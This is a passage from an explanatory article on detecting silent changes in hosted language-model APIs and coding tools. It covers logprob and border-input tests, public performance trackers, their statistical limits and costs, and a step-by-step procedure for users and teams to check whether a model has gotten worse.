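A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an *S* of 0.10 or more. The software pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates *S*, repeating this many times. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* that large, the p-value is 0.004, and the system has probably changed.

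One letter is enough because changes such as further training usually affect all of a model's weights, and so its probabilities on unrelated prompts. To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, adding random noise or removing weights. The method could detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while a test using 100 algebra questions needed about one in sixteen. Averaged over all the alterations, it scored only slightly better than the algebra test (0.915 against 0.878, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the margins of error overlap. The two tests differ much more in price, since at GPT-4.1's rates, sending the one-letter prompt every hour costs about $0.14 a year and asking the algebra questions every hour costs $332.

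The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (the online access points providers offer for particular models) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which different companies host in their own ways. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

For this monitoring, the researchers replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would have missed many smaller changes. The researchers also couldn't confirm the changes they flagged. Two providers didn't reply to their questions, and two others declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

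### When a service reveals no logprobs

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", very short prompts for which two possible first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied in probability.

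A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are tied as the model's most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, rounding differences decide between them, so the same prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then produces the same token every time. Border inputs, like tasks that a model passes half the time, are therefore useful for detecting small changes.

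To find border inputs, which are prompts where two answers are about equally likely, the software sends many random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes only three answers per prompt. If the two answers to a prompt are still equally likely, all three will match one time in four. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand, so if it does, the model has very probably changed.

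In tests on altered models, this method scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the best earlier method that used only text needed $67 to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had publicly announced one of them, which is better confirmation than the earlier study had. On 29 January, it began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. But these were mostly cheap endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about the expensive models that people argue about most. The method also fails when a model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning, because the first token is hidden too.

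### What these methods miss

Both methods show that something changed, but not whether the model got worse. A provider may have moved to new chips, fixed a bug or swapped in a weaker model. *RADE* (2026) makes a similar point about tracking how often a system switches between answering, declining and passing a request to a person. A switch may be an improvement, so the statistic only identifies requests that someone should inspect.

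Regular checks can also miss a fault that affects few requests. The 2025 routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If it had affected requests at random, 24 hourly checks would have had about an 18% chance of catching it at least once, and a single odd response would barely have changed the average.

Tests of the API also miss faults in the harness, the product around the model. All three changes behind the Claude Code complaints were in the harness, so sending "x" to the API would have revealed none of them. A provider could also recognise such an unusual prompt and keep the model's answer to it constant, though the provider would risk embarrassment if anyone found out.

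### Public trackers

To catch faults in the harness, someone has to run the whole product. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that does this by giving the latest version of Claude Code 50 programming tasks every day. It publishes the success rate, token use, running time and cost. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying that it is not affiliated with the companies that make the models, and that Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project.

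The table gives Marginlab's thresholds for a statistically significant change. The tracker would detect a real drop the size of the threshold only about half the time, so the last column estimates the size of drop it would detect 80% of the time.

| Period | Tasks | Threshold | Drop caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | about 20 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | about 7 points |
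| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 points | about 3 points |

Short faults are especially hard to detect. Willison reported one in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, about a third of a week. If a fault like that lowered the success rate by ten points, the weekly average would fall by only 3.4 points, which is below the weekly threshold, and each day's drop would usually be below the daily threshold. An automated run also probably never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it wouldn't have triggered the bug that deleted Claude's old reasoning.

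Daily checks produce false alarms too. At a 5% significance level, a tracker that tests an unchanged system daily for 30 days has about a 79% chance of raising at least one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes thresholds that stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results, but they are about twice as high, so a tracker that used them would miss more real declines.

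Cost is the other difficulty. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, an earlier project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### A procedure for a user or a team

A user who suspects a model has gotten worse can't do much to confirm it without a record of how the model behaved before, so they need to start keeping one while the model still seems fine.

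1. **Save about 40 tasks from real work.** Keep the exact prompts and files, and write down what counts as success. Include easy tasks, borderline ones and a few that the model usually fails.
2. **Record the whole system.** Note the model version, harness version, effort setting, any custom instructions and the date.
3. **Run every task five times and keep the answers.** If the tasks vary in difficulty as in the earlier example, 200 runs before and 200 after will reliably detect a drop of about eight points on these tasks. Run a control model on the same tasks if possible.
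4. **Repeat the runs when something seems wrong.** Start each task from the same files, and spread the runs over several days and times in case the fault comes and goes. Decide the number of runs in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look bad makes a false alarm more likely.
5. **Score the old and new answers together, blind.** Ask someone else to remove the dates and shuffle them. This keeps the scorer's suspicions out of the result, and it applies the same criteria to both sets even if the scorer's standards have changed since the first run.
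6. **Count the tasks that got worse and the tasks that got better.** *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this by counting a task as solved only if every run succeeds. If 14 tasks got worse and 4 got better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. With 9 and 3, it would occur about 15% of the time.
7. **Allow for an inconclusive result.** *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a decline only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It clears the new version only if the test had enough power to find such a drop. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", which will often be the honest answer for a small test.
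8. **Look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.** Try the old effort setting, then an older version of the harness, then the same model through the API. If the old results come back after one of these changes, that layer is the likely culprit.

A team whose product depends on a model can run the same tests before adopting each update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block an update until someone has reviewed the failures. These checks can't block a change that the provider makes without renaming the model, so the team also needs to run the tests on a schedule. *RADE* suggests adding a fresh set of tasks each time, because the old tasks may gradually stop resembling what the team's users ask for.
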